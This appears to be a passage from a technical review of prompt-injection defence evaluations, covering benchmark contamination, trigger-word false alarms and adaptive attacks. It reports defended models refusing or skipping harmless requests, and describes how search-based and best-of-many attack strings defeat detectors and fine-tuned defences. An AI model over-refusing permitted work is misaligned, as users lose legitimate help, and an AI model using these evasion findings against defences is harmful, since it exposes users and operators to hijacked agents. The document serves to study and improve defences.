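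PIGuard's 2.1% understates how well it recognises AgentDojo attacks. Liu chose the 1% threshold on 585 harmless outputs from the attacked runs, but harmless outputs are by definition unchanged from the clean run, so the 585 are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each attack template in this test. A 1% limit allows only one or two false alarms among the 195, so a couple of harmless outputs with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks. The Llama judge's 55.3% has a confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2% for the same reason.

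At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the attacks and flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Its AUC was 0.83 on AgentDojo and 0.99 on BIPIA. PIGuard can therefore still partly distinguish attacks from harmless text on AgentDojo, but it loses precision at strict thresholds. Some of the false alarms are due to formatting. When Liu removed the field names from the outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Even after this change, it caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

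Changing the attack templates within AgentDojo affected the detectors' ranking far less than changing the benchmark did. Liu repeated the test with five other templates, and the six best detectors stayed in the same order. Across all fifteen detectors, the published rates give a rank correlation of about 0.85 between the two template sets. High agreement is unsurprising, because two of the five templates are variants of one in the first set and both sets use the same harmless outputs. An evaluator who varied only the templates might have concluded that the ranking was reliable.

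All the attacks are also fixed texts from public benchmarks. An attacker who knows the detector would evade it more often, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds.

### PIGuard's training data

PIGuard's developers published their training data. Liu searched it for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 of every clean BIPIA text, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. The data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, made up of emails, tables and code answers, some containing attacks.

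BIPIA's own developers had divided its attack strings into a training half and a test half. The search compared both halves with PIGuard's data:

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
|---|---|
| Text attacks, training half | 65 of 75 |
| Code attacks, training half | 6 of 50 |
| Text and code attacks, test half | 0 of 125 |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code texts | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

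PIGuard's developers therefore seem not to have trained it on the test half, and the main results above use only that half. PIGuard detects 97.9% of attacks from both halves combined and 95.1% of those from the test half alone, so memorised attack strings can explain very little of the score.

This test doesn't show that PIGuard has learned to detect injections in general, because both halves of BIPIA come from the same generator and are inserted into the same kinds of email, table and code. The test attacks are therefore in-distribution in nearly everything except their exact words. The test can rule out the shallowest kind of memorisation, but not reliance on templates or surface cues. A standard train-test split has this weakness whenever one process generates both parts.

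A defence's training data can also include a benchmark's carrier texts, even when the attack strings are held out. Almost a third of BIPIA's clean emails were in PIGuard's training data, and Liu gives no separate score for the rest. PIGuard could be recognising some harmless emails from training, which would help keep its false-positive rate on BIPIA at 0.2%.

The search finds only verbatim copies, so it misses paraphrases and unpublished data. This hardly matters for PIGuard, because the copies are enough to show that its developers trained it on BIPIA inputs. But when a search finds nothing, the defence may still have been trained on benchmark inputs.

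### Known attack strings in unfamiliar inputs

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions. They appear in 111 short prompts, each joining an attack to a generic task sentence, and never inside a tool's response. On τ-bench, Liu put all 62 instructions into product names, which allows a comparison of the 53 that PIGuard trained on with the 9 that it did not, in the same kind of input.

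PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of the 53 familiar strings and 55.8% of those containing an unfamiliar one. If familiarity helped, the first rate should have been higher than the second. Liu concludes that prior exposure to an attack's text does not help detection when the input around it is new.

The comparison is a good idea, but only nine of the 62 instructions were unfamiliar. If the attacks were spread evenly across instructions, those nine account for about 85 of the 584 injected outputs, and chance alone could move a rate based on 85 outputs by ten points in either direction. The nine might also be easier to detect for reasons unrelated to training. Scoring both groups with a detector trained on none of the 62 would test this, but Horizon-Labs can't serve as that detector because it caught everything. The result makes a large benefit from memorising the strings unlikely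 but doesn't rule out a modest one.

The comparison also has the same limitation as the BIPIA split. The nine unfamiliar instructions come from the same collection as the other 53, so a detector that had learned InjecAgent's general style would do better on both groups equally. There is some sign of this in the overall τ-bench results, where PIGuard caught 52.7% and the five older detectors from ProtectAI, JasperLS and TestSavant caught between 10% and 30%. PIGuard may be a better classifier than those five, but its AgentDojo result gives little support to that explanation. Three of the five beat it there, and none of AgentDojo's attack templates appear in its training data.

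### Horizon-Labs and the form of the training inputs

Horizon-Labs is the other detector whose training data Liu could check. Its developers publish the script that assembles the data from public sources, and they removed evaluation texts from it. Liu searched the five sources that contain injections in documents or tool responses and found no BIPIA attacks, AgentDojo templates or InjecAgent instructions. Horizon-Labs still leads both agent benchmarks. Its training data resembles theirs in form, since it contains structured tool outputs with instructions planted in them.

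Liu infers that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, whether or not the attack strings were in its training data. The results for PIGuard and Horizon-Labs fit this inference, but those for the other detectors fit it less well. Sheltron's developers also report training it on agent inputs, yet it catches only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks, while Prompt-Guard-2 catches 69.4% although its developers report no such training. Horizon-Labs is also newer than PIGuard and reads 2,048 tokens at a time rather than 512. To isolate the effect of form, someone would have to train two copies of the same model on the same attacks, with the attacks written as short prompts for one copy and placed inside tool outputs for the other.

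Prismor's results suggest that the form of the attack matters as well as the form of the input. Its developers fine-tuned it on prompts, not tool outputs, yet it catches 72.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo. Liu attributes this to AgentDojo's templates, which address the model openly, much as a direct injection does, while the attacks in τ-bench product names and BIPIA emails don't.

The benchmarks also differ in what the attacker wants. In AgentDojo, the attacker always wants an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes attacks where the attacker wants only an unrelated, harmless task done, and nearly every detector does worst on these. PIGuard caught 93% of them, an early version of Prompt-Guard caught 39%, and nothing else caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of BIPIA's two kinds of code attack but only 1% of attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's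 own question. The judge may have missed these last attacks because its prompt is about actions and tasks the user did not request, but Liu tried no other prompt.

PIGuard drops from 95.1% on BIPIA to 2.1% on AgentDojo. The attack wording, goals and format all change between the two benchmarks, so these figures cannot show how much each change contributed to the drop.

### Other defences on other benchmarks

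Liu's study covers only detectors and judges. Geng and colleagues ran eight defences of several kinds on existing benchmarks and on thirteen datasets of their own. PISanitizer and DataFilter remove suspicious text, SecAlign++ is a fine-tuned model from the SecAlign family, and DataSentinel, PromptGuard, Attention Tracker and PIGuard are detectors. The eighth defence, from *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), prompts an ordinary language model to find and delete injected text.

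The table gives attack success rates and leaves out Attention Tracker, which blocks too much to be useful. WASP is a benchmark for web agents, reduced here to 84 single pages. The last column is the average over the thirteen datasets, where attackers use the plain command to try to plant phishing links, adverts and false error messages that fit the document.

| Defence | OpenPromptInjection | SEP | AgentDojo | WASP | New datasets |
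|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 72% | 42% | 37% | 56% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 3% | 7% | 38% | 11% |
| DataFilter | 7% | 1% | 8% | 27% | 37% |
| PromptArmor | 31% | 69% | 6% | 37% | 50% |
| DataSentinel | 0% | 29% | 32% | 25% | 26% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 0% | 22% | 2% | 30% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 27% |
| SecAlign++ | 1% | 1% | 0% | 6% | 4% |

Most of these defences look close to perfect on the first two benchmarks. PIGuard and PromptGuard let no attack through on either, yet on the new datasets they stopped only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. PISanitizer did well everywhere except on WASP, where it made no difference. SecAlign++ is the only defence in the table that kept attack success below 10% on every benchmark, but it reduced ordinary performance. On AgentDojo under attack, its agent completed 19% of the users' tasks, compared with 52%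 for the undefended agent.

PIGuard's 15% on AgentDojo is consistent with Liu's finding that it catches only 2.1% of the attacks there, because the two figures come from different thresholds. Geng and colleagues used the default threshold, at which Liu also found that PIGuard catches most of the attacks. At that threshold, it also raises false alarms on a fifth of harmless outputs. Geng and colleagues don't report task completion for detectors on AgentDojo, so their results don't show the effect of these false alarms.

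Some differences between datasets are unrelated to the attack. The same kind of plain command, with the same four goals, goes into short Wikipedia passages from SQuAD and into long government reports. With PIGuard, attack success fell from 86% to 15% on the passages but only from 85% to 80% on the reports. This may be because Liu's set-up cuts off inputs at PIGuard's limit of 512 tokens, which could remove the injection from a long report. That would be a failure to generalise to longer inputs rather than memorisation.

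The language model behind the defence varies too. Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent on AgentDojo and the much smaller Qwen3-4B on SEP and their own datasets. PromptArmor cut attack success by 86% on AgentDojo and by 4% on SEP. Its performance depends heavily on the model that does the checking. In their own AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues found that PromptArmor missed 0.1% of injected texts with GPT-4.1 and 26.6% with Qwen3-8B in non-reasoning mode. If the checking model also changed between the benchmarks, that change could account for much of the difference between PromptArmor's results on AgentDojo and SEP.

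### Testing a judge model for memorised benchmarks

PromptArmor has no training set of attacks to search, but the language model it uses may have been trained on AgentDojo, since the benchmark is public. Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 for this. With that model, PromptArmor reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 54.5% to zero.

Shi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 had memorised the AgentDojo benchmark. They cut each sample in two at a random point, gave the model the first part, and compared its continuation with the real second part. They scored similarity based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, and counted a sample as memorised if its score exceeded 0.6. The average score was 0.34, and 3.5% of the samples scored above 0.6. They conclude that GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have memorised the benchmark.

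This test detects near-verbatim recall and little else. A model trained on AgentDojo may be able to recognise its attacks without being able to reproduce them. The attacks in this evaluation use only four templates, and most of the text in the samples is not from the templates, so a model could have learned all four and still fail to complete most samples. The average similarity of 0.34 is also hard to interpret without a figure for comparable texts that cannot have been in GPT-4.1's training data. PIGuard gained no measurable benefit from 53 familiar strings, which suggests that near-verbatim recall is probably the wrong thing to look for.

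A stronger check is to run PromptArmor with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released before AgentDojo existed. In this test, PromptArmor reduced attack success to 6.8%, but it missed 15.7% of injected texts and flagged 11.2% of harmless ones. These results depended largely on the prompt defining "prompt injection", a term unfamiliar to the model. Without the definition, GPT-3.5 missed 60.2% of injected texts. A model can therefore detect injections fairly well without having seen AgentDojo in training. It is unclear whether memory of AgentDojo contributes to the near-perfect results of newer models, because those models are also more capable.

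Liu's Llama judge provides similar evidence. The model's training data ends in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo's release, yet the judge catches about as many AgentDojo attacks as the Qwen judge does. Comparing dates rules out the benchmark's own text as training data, but some of its attack structures are older. For example, one AgentDojo template uses the order to ignore previous instructions, which dates from 2022.

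### Disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of the largest models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to rely on what they disclose. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic describes four tests of indirect injection and mentions training for one of them, the browser test. That test consists of 129 environments "never seen during training", with attacks by professional red-teamers. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking, compared with 31.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

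Anthropic does not say whether the attack structures were new as well as the environments, so the test may have used familiar kinds of attack on unfamiliar web pages. Anthropic has probably used the environments to test more than one model, since VentureBeat describes 129 held-out web environments in the card for Opus 4.8. Even if no model trains on them, developers who compare scores across releases can come to favour methods that suit this test.

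Anthropic makes no comparable statement about the tests of coding, computer use and a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan. In the same card's chapter on alignment, Anthropic says that evaluations avoid the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios used in training unless marked otherwise, but this statement covers only that chapter.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more specific about jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. OpenAI also held out the attackers in the longer, adaptive tests. This is close to holding out an attack family, with families defined by attacker model.

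The section on prompt injection has no such statement. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, in both training and the internal tests. The test attacks may all be new strings, but they come from the same source as the training attacks, as with the two halves of BIPIA. On the internal tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21% for Astra, a cut of 94%. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a cut of 69%. The two cuts are not strictly comparable, because the Gray Swan figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, and Astra had its safeguards on.

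Internal and external test results can also be compared for the three versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives their results on GPT-Red's indirect attacks, and Anthropic tested all three on 1,130 Gray Swan attacks that it selected.

| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
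| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The three models rank in opposite order on the two tests. Luna did best against OpenAI's own attacker and worst against the attacks Gray Swan collected from human competitors. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the differences in the first column are small. But a buyer who compared these models only on the internal test would have picked the one that did worst on the external test.

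However, an external test may not be held out. Anthropic built the Gray Swan benchmark with Gray Swan, two government institutes and other model developers, and neither company says whether it trained on attacks from earlier rounds of the competition.

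## Harmless test inputs that reveal learned cues

A drop in detection between two benchmarks shows that something the defence learned did not carry over, but it seldom shows what. Harmless inputs can help to identify it. The evaluator changes one surface feature of a text that contains no attack and checks whether the defence reacts. For example, a detector may pass a supplier's email about delivery dates but block the same email with "please ignore our last invoice" added. If it passes the email with "please check our last invoice" instead, the word "ignore" is the likely cause.

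Li and colleagues propose testing for trigger words by comparing three versions of a harmless prompt: the original, one with a suspect word inserted, and one with a control word of similar length and grammatical role. If the defence relies on the suspect word, inserting it should make rejection much more likely, while the control word should make almost no difference.

Li and colleagues tested whether Llama-3 and Mistral rely on position, trigger words or familiar topics. They tested each model without a defence, with StruQ and with SecAlign. Some of their experiments follow this design much more closely than others.

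### The second of two questions

For the position test, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for an answer to each. They counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so empty replies and replies that skip a question both count. The table gives refusal rates on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Defence | MMLU, first | MMLU, second | GPQA, first | GPQA, second |
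|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

The GPQA figures come from 50 questions per position. The Llama-3 figures for MMLU are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per position, although the paper lists 1,204 in total. The third benchmark, AIME, has only 30 problems, 15 per position, and no model solved any of them. On Llama-3, SecAlign's 20% refusal rate for AIME problems in the second position amounts to three refusals, compared with one for the undefended model.

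According to the appendix, the rates for undefended models come from questions asked one at a time, so the table doesn't show how those models handle two questions together. A follow-up with five questions per prompt partly addresses this. Undefended Mistral answered at a steady rate across all five positions, while the StruQ version's rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

A bigger problem is where the second question was placed. In the Llama-3 prompt, the first question is in the user's turn and the second is in a separate turn labelled "input". Li and colleagues say they follow the prompt format of the defences they test, and *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) uses a turn with that label for untrusted data. In one of its training examples, the user's turn contains a request for a recipe, and the input turn contains "omelette" and a question about the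 origins of yoga. The model should give the recipe and ignore the yoga question. A defended Llama-3 does much the same thing when it answers the first exam question and skips the second.

This is not quite the intended behaviour, because the system message explicitly asks for both answers. But the 90% could come from a model that disregards late text or from one that disregards the data field. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a case that fits the second explanation. When the user asked Meta-SecAlign to follow instructions in a document, the model ignored both the real task there and the injected one.

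The Mistral prompt has no such boundary. Both questions are in the same instruction block, so nothing in the defences' design justifies skipping the second one, yet the refusal rates are 62.2% and 89.6%. The Mistral results are therefore better evidence of a learned shortcut than the more striking StruQ figure on Llama-3. That shortcut could be suspicion of late text, but it could also be a habit of stopping after the first answer, since StruQ and SecAlign train models to give one answer to one trusted instruction. A control fine-tuned on the same tasks without injections, like the one Khan and P used, would help separate these explanations.

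Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for a position cue because they changed the training data. SecAlign's simulated injections always come at the end of the data. In AgentDojo, the user's request is often the last instruction in the prompt, after those in the system message. A Llama-3.3-70B model trained with injections only at the end returned an empty message when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. That request was in the trusted field, so ignoring it cannot be intended behaviour.

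Chen and colleagues then placed about half of the training injections at the start of the data. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack rose from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success rose only from zero to 1.9%. The position cue can't explain the whole 69-point gain, because the undefended model completes just 59.8% of the tasks. The training therefore also fixed something unrelated to the defence, and Chen and colleagues don't know why. Varying the position was also not enough by itself, since completion with varied positions was only 15.5% when the training answers came from an older OpenAI model instead of the model being trained.

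In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found a similar contrast at the first step of AgentDojo tasks, before the agent has received any outside text. SecAlign on Llama-3-8B refused to act on 47.4% of the 97 tasks, compared with 1.0% for the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign, built on the newer Llama-3.1, refused none. StruQ failed more often than SecAlign, but mostly by producing malformed tool calls, which looks more like damage to the model's ability to format calls than a reaction to a cue.

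### Words that are common in attacks

The standard harmless test for trigger words is NotInject, a set of 339 prompts introduced in *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024). Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three human evaluators removed irrelevant words from the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, 113 with one of the words, 113 with two and 113 with three. A typical sentence might ask whether it is safe to ignore a warning in one's code.

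In 2024, ProtectAI-v2 wrongly flagged 43.4% of the prompts, and three other open detectors, from FMOPS, Deepset and Meta, wrongly flagged 94% to 99%. Those three also flagged at least 65% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their false alarms.

Li and colleagues ran the detectors on the 113 prompts with three trigger words, then deleted those words and ran the detectors again. Deleting the words comes closer to changing one feature at a time. The table shows the share of harmless prompts flagged.

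| Defence | Ordinary prompts | Three trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 2.2% | 7.1% | |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | |
| Mistral, undefended | 0.9% | 2.7% | |
| Mistral, StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
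| Prompt-Guard-2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Deleting the words removed more than half of ProtectAI-v2's false alarms and nearly all of Prompt-Guard-2's, which is good evidence that both react to those words. Deepset's rate barely changed, so something else must cause its false alarms on these prompts. But deleting words can also break a sentence, and Li and colleagues did not test deleting other words for comparison.

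Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that inserting a single trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%. This overstates the result, because each prompt contains three trigger words and the first column comes from entirely different prompts. They also write that matched control words had no such effect, but they give no figures, so readers can't check the most important comparison in the design.

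The figures for Llama-3 and Mistral are even weaker evidence. Li and colleagues asked these models whether each prompt was an injection and counted a "yes" as a refusal, rather than giving them the prompts as ordinary requests. StruQ and SecAlign don't train a model to answer that question. The SecAlign version of Llama-3 flagged 18 of the 113 prompts, compared with eight for the undefended model, and the SecAlign version of Mistral flagged none.

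In 2024, Li and Liu found that LakeraGuard flagged 12.4% of the full set, or 42 prompts. Li and colleagues found that it flagged 58.5% of the three-word subset, or about 66 prompts. The choice of prompts cannot explain this difference, because the full set includes the subset. LakeraGuard is a commercial service, so its model or settings may have changed between the two tests.

Newer detectors often do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety filters, which look for many kinds of harmful content. Its own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. Granite flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. Adding a component can also make a system flag more harmless prompts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), one extra detector raised the number flagged from 3 to 13 of 339.

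### Training the false alarms away

Li and Liu also trained a detector, InjecGuard, now known as PIGuard. When they added 435 injections in 17 formats, such as spreadsheets and log files, to its training data, it caught more attacks (76.0%, up from 70.2%) but also flagged more of the harmless inputs in NotInject (35.7%, up from 24.8%). Covering more kinds of attack in training can therefore strengthen a detector's reliance on trigger words when there are no harmless examples to balance them.

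To correct this, Li and Liu fed every token in the vocabulary to the detector, one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with the sentences included. The retrained detector flagged 12.7% of the harmless inputs in NotInject and caught 77.4% of attacks.

Li and Liu stress that the method uses no dataset of false alarms. But the same language model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences, each with one to three suspect words, so NotInject closely resembles the retrained detector's training data. The improvement may not extend to harmless text written in other ways. Liu measured many false alarms from PIGuard on tool outputs, which suggests that it doesn't extend very far.

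To test this limit, Shire and Kim (2026) collected 1,472 harmless prompts for *PIDS-Bench* that discuss security or resemble injections. They had 600 written to fixed guidelines and took the other 872 from public collections. Detectors they trained themselves scored well on ordinary test data. One had an F1 (a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct) above 0.98, but it still flagged about a third of the harmless prompts from public collections.

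Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the 600 written prompts, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more look-alikes did not help. Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem either. With F1 kept at 0.95 or higher, the best of Shire and Kim's three detector types still averaged a 22.6% false-positive rate on the public prompts. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower. They did not try training on look-alikes from the public collections, which might have closed the gap.

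A detector can memorise a harmless test set just as it can a set of attacks. Once developers train it on sentences built like those in NotInject, a low false-positive rate on NotInject no longer shows that the detector has stopped relying on trigger words.

### Unfamiliar topics

The evidence for the topic shortcut is the weakest of the three. Li and colleagues reason that StruQ and SecAlign train on a narrow range of topics, so a defended model should do worse on topics outside that range. They report average accuracy on GPQA, MMLU and AIME.

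| Model | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 31.6% | 12.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral | 23.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |

The test has no comparison with familiar topics, so general damage to the model could explain the drops. The figures may also come from the position test. The appendix describes this test as using single questions, but five of the six averages match, to within rounding, the position test's averages across both question positions. If the data are the same, much of the lost accuracy comes from second questions that went unanswered. On the first MMLU question, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign. The loss was much larger on the second question, where StruQ's accuracy was 5%.

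Chen and colleagues' results are also evidence against a strong topic effect. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.7% on MMLU and 30.8% on GPQA with SecAlign, compared with 72.0% and 31.3% undefended. These results come from a different model and training run, but a general tendency to avoid unfamiliar subjects should have appeared there too.

### From false alarms to missed attacks

Relying on a single cue can make a defence both block harmless inputs and miss attacks. A detector that relies on the word "ignore" will block a harmless question about how to ignore a compiler warning and may pass an injection that avoids the word. There is evidence that relying on position also leads to both errors. Models trained with injections only at the end of the data tend to ignore a legitimate final request, and *SecAlign* (2024), the paper that introduced the defence, reports that StruQ and SecAlign both protect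 less well against injections at the start of the data than at the end. Injections at the start are unlikely to be harder to resist in general, because undefended models follow injections at the end most often.

However, removing the cue from training does not always reduce missed attacks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, attack success on SEP was 4.0% whether the training injections appeared only at the end or in varied positions, though this figure doesn't separate the attacks by position.

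Li and Zhao report that the same models refuse harmless texts and miss attacks, but the connection between these errors is doubtful. They tested the models on 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings" and 289 attacks written to avoid obvious keywords. StruQ on Llama-3-8B refused 70.5% of the harmless texts and only 37.4% of the attacks, while the undefended model refused none of the harmless texts and 82.7% of the attacks. Many of these attacks are direct requests for harmful content, for example under the pretext of writing a novel. StruQ doesn't train a model to refuse such requests, so the lower refusal rate may be due to damage to the original safety training rather than reliance on keywords.

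False alarms alone don't imply that a defence will miss new attacks. The first version of Meta's PromptGuard flagged 99% of the harmless inputs in NotInject and caught 97% of the attacks in Li and Liu's tests. *LongPIBench* (2026) found the same pattern in long documents with injections that claim false authority. On paper reviews, DataSentinel flagged every document, harmless or injected, while a DeBERTa classifier flagged none. A detector that blocks nearly everything also blocks new attacks. To find out whether a cue found with harmless text also causes missed attacks, an evaluator has to remove that cue from working injections and measure detection again.

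## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, either from knowing how the defence works or from watching which attempts succeed. An evaluator who removes a cue from working injections, by contrast, decides on the change before the test begins. Most of the held-out attacks described so far were fixed texts. Tests with fixed texts estimate how often a new attack succeeds on average, which may be far below the success rate of an attacker who keeps trying.

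### From the average to the worst case

Suppose a test has a set of attacks $A$ and a set of inputs $X$, and let $s(a,x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on input $x$ and 0 if it fails. The same results then give three success rates:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|A||X|}\sum_{a,x} s(a,x)}_{\text{average}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{a}\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x} s(a,x)}_{\text{best single attack}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x}\max_{a} s(a,x)}_{\text{best attack for each input}}$$

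A held-out test normally reports the average success rate across attack strings. Khan and P also measured success when the attacker chooses the best string, using v1, their fine-tuned model that picks from named options. With no further defence, their 34 held-out strings that aim for a particular option succeed on 23.2% of items on average. The best single string succeeds on 60.6%, and picking the best string for each item gives 87.0%. The increase from 23.2% to 87.0% comes entirely from choosing among existing strings.

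The table shows how success grows with the number of strings the attacker can try on each item. The informed sanitiser is the one Khan and P wrote with the held-out families in mind.

| Defence | 1 string | 5 strings | 10 strings | All 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v1) | 23.2% | 53.9% | 65.3% | 87.0% |
| Frozen sanitiser | 18.1% | 48.6% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Options renamed A, B, C | 20.8% | 50.4% | 64.9% | 92.9% |
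| Informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the tuned families | 5.3% | 15.0% | 26.2% | 57.9% |

The frozen sanitiser lowers attack success by 22% for a single string but by only 3% for the best of 34. Its rules probably stop a few strings on nearly every item and have little effect on the rest, so an attacker with a choice can use another string. The informed sanitiser lowers success by 43% for one string and by 38% when the attacker can choose from all 34, so a defence can still work against an attacker who has a choice.

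If each string's success on an item were independent of the others, trying all 34 would work even more often than it did. Behind the frozen sanitiser, the exact average over the strings is 18.3%, slightly different from the table's figure, which comes from random draws. Independence would then give

$$1 - (1 - 0.183)^{34} \approx 99.9\%$$

instead of the observed 84.2%. For the fine-tuned model, an average of 5% would give $1 - 0.95^{34} \approx 82.5\%$, compared with an observed 58%. Differences in strength between strings can't explain the shortfall, because under independence they would push the expected figure higher still. The successes must therefore cluster on the same items. Some items fall to many strings, while 16% of them resist all 34 behind the sanitiser and 42% do with the fine-tuned model.

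Picking the best string for each item requires seeing the outcomes. Khan and P count an item as a success if any of the 34 strings succeeds on it. Someone who submits one support ticket and never learns where the software sent it can't pick the best string this way, and a string chosen at random would succeed 18.3% of the time. Such an attacker could send all 34 versions, but that would give the company 34 chances to notice.

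An attacker could get some of the missing information by testing on a copy of the model. The released Laya is public, and the strings that work best on it also tend to work best on v1 (a rank correlation of 0.95). The attacker could learn from this which strings are strong in general, but not which one will work on a particular ticket. The 84.2% is therefore an upper limit only for an attacker restricted to these strings. An attacker who writes new text could exceed it, and Khan and P did not run such an attack.

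### Defences under attack by search

An automated search can write new attacks, using the result of each to improve the next. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that training a safety guard, a model that checks content for harm, cut attack success from 75% to about 1% on attack structures left out of the training. An automated search against the trained guard still succeeded on 47 of 50 items.

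The best-known results of this kind come from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Reported attack success had originally been near zero for most of these defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, attack success rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. It also passed 90% against ProtectAI's detector and PromptGuard, and reached 71% against PIGuard.

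People did better than the automated methods. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. For every scenario in that subset, at least one participant in a competition with more than 500 entrants succeeded.

These results assume a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence, assumed a large computing budget and, for the detectors, gave the search access to the detector's confidence score. They tested each defence on its own benchmark, so they warn against ranking the defences by these rates. They attribute the failures to developers fitting defences to small, fixed sets of attacks. They argue that training helps only if it generates new attacks as the model changes, as CoDeL's does, and even then only against the kind of attack it generates.

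*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier versions. The company first tested the model on 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the fine-tuning data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

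They then ran three search methods against Gemini 2.5 itself to find attacks that would extract a passport number. Each figure below is the success rate of the best attack found, measured on conversations that the search had not used.

| Tool | Search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in the fine-tuning data) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
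| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (left out) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training reduced attack success by 47 percentage points on average, much less than the drop from 92% to 18% had suggested. Shi, Lin and colleagues say that without the second test they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

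The calendar tool also makes this a held-out test. With Actor Critic and Beam Search, the relative cut is about the same on both tools, giving transfer ratios of 1.00 and 1.06. With TAP, it falls from 46% on email to 5% on the calendar, a ratio of 0.12. Protection seems to have carried over to the new tool against the first two methods, but much less against TAP, the strongest. Each cell rests on a single best attack, so some of this could be luck in the search. Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0, so it is hard to say how much of any change came from the fine-tuning. The same three methods had also supplied attacks for the training data, so the result can't show how the model would resist a different one.

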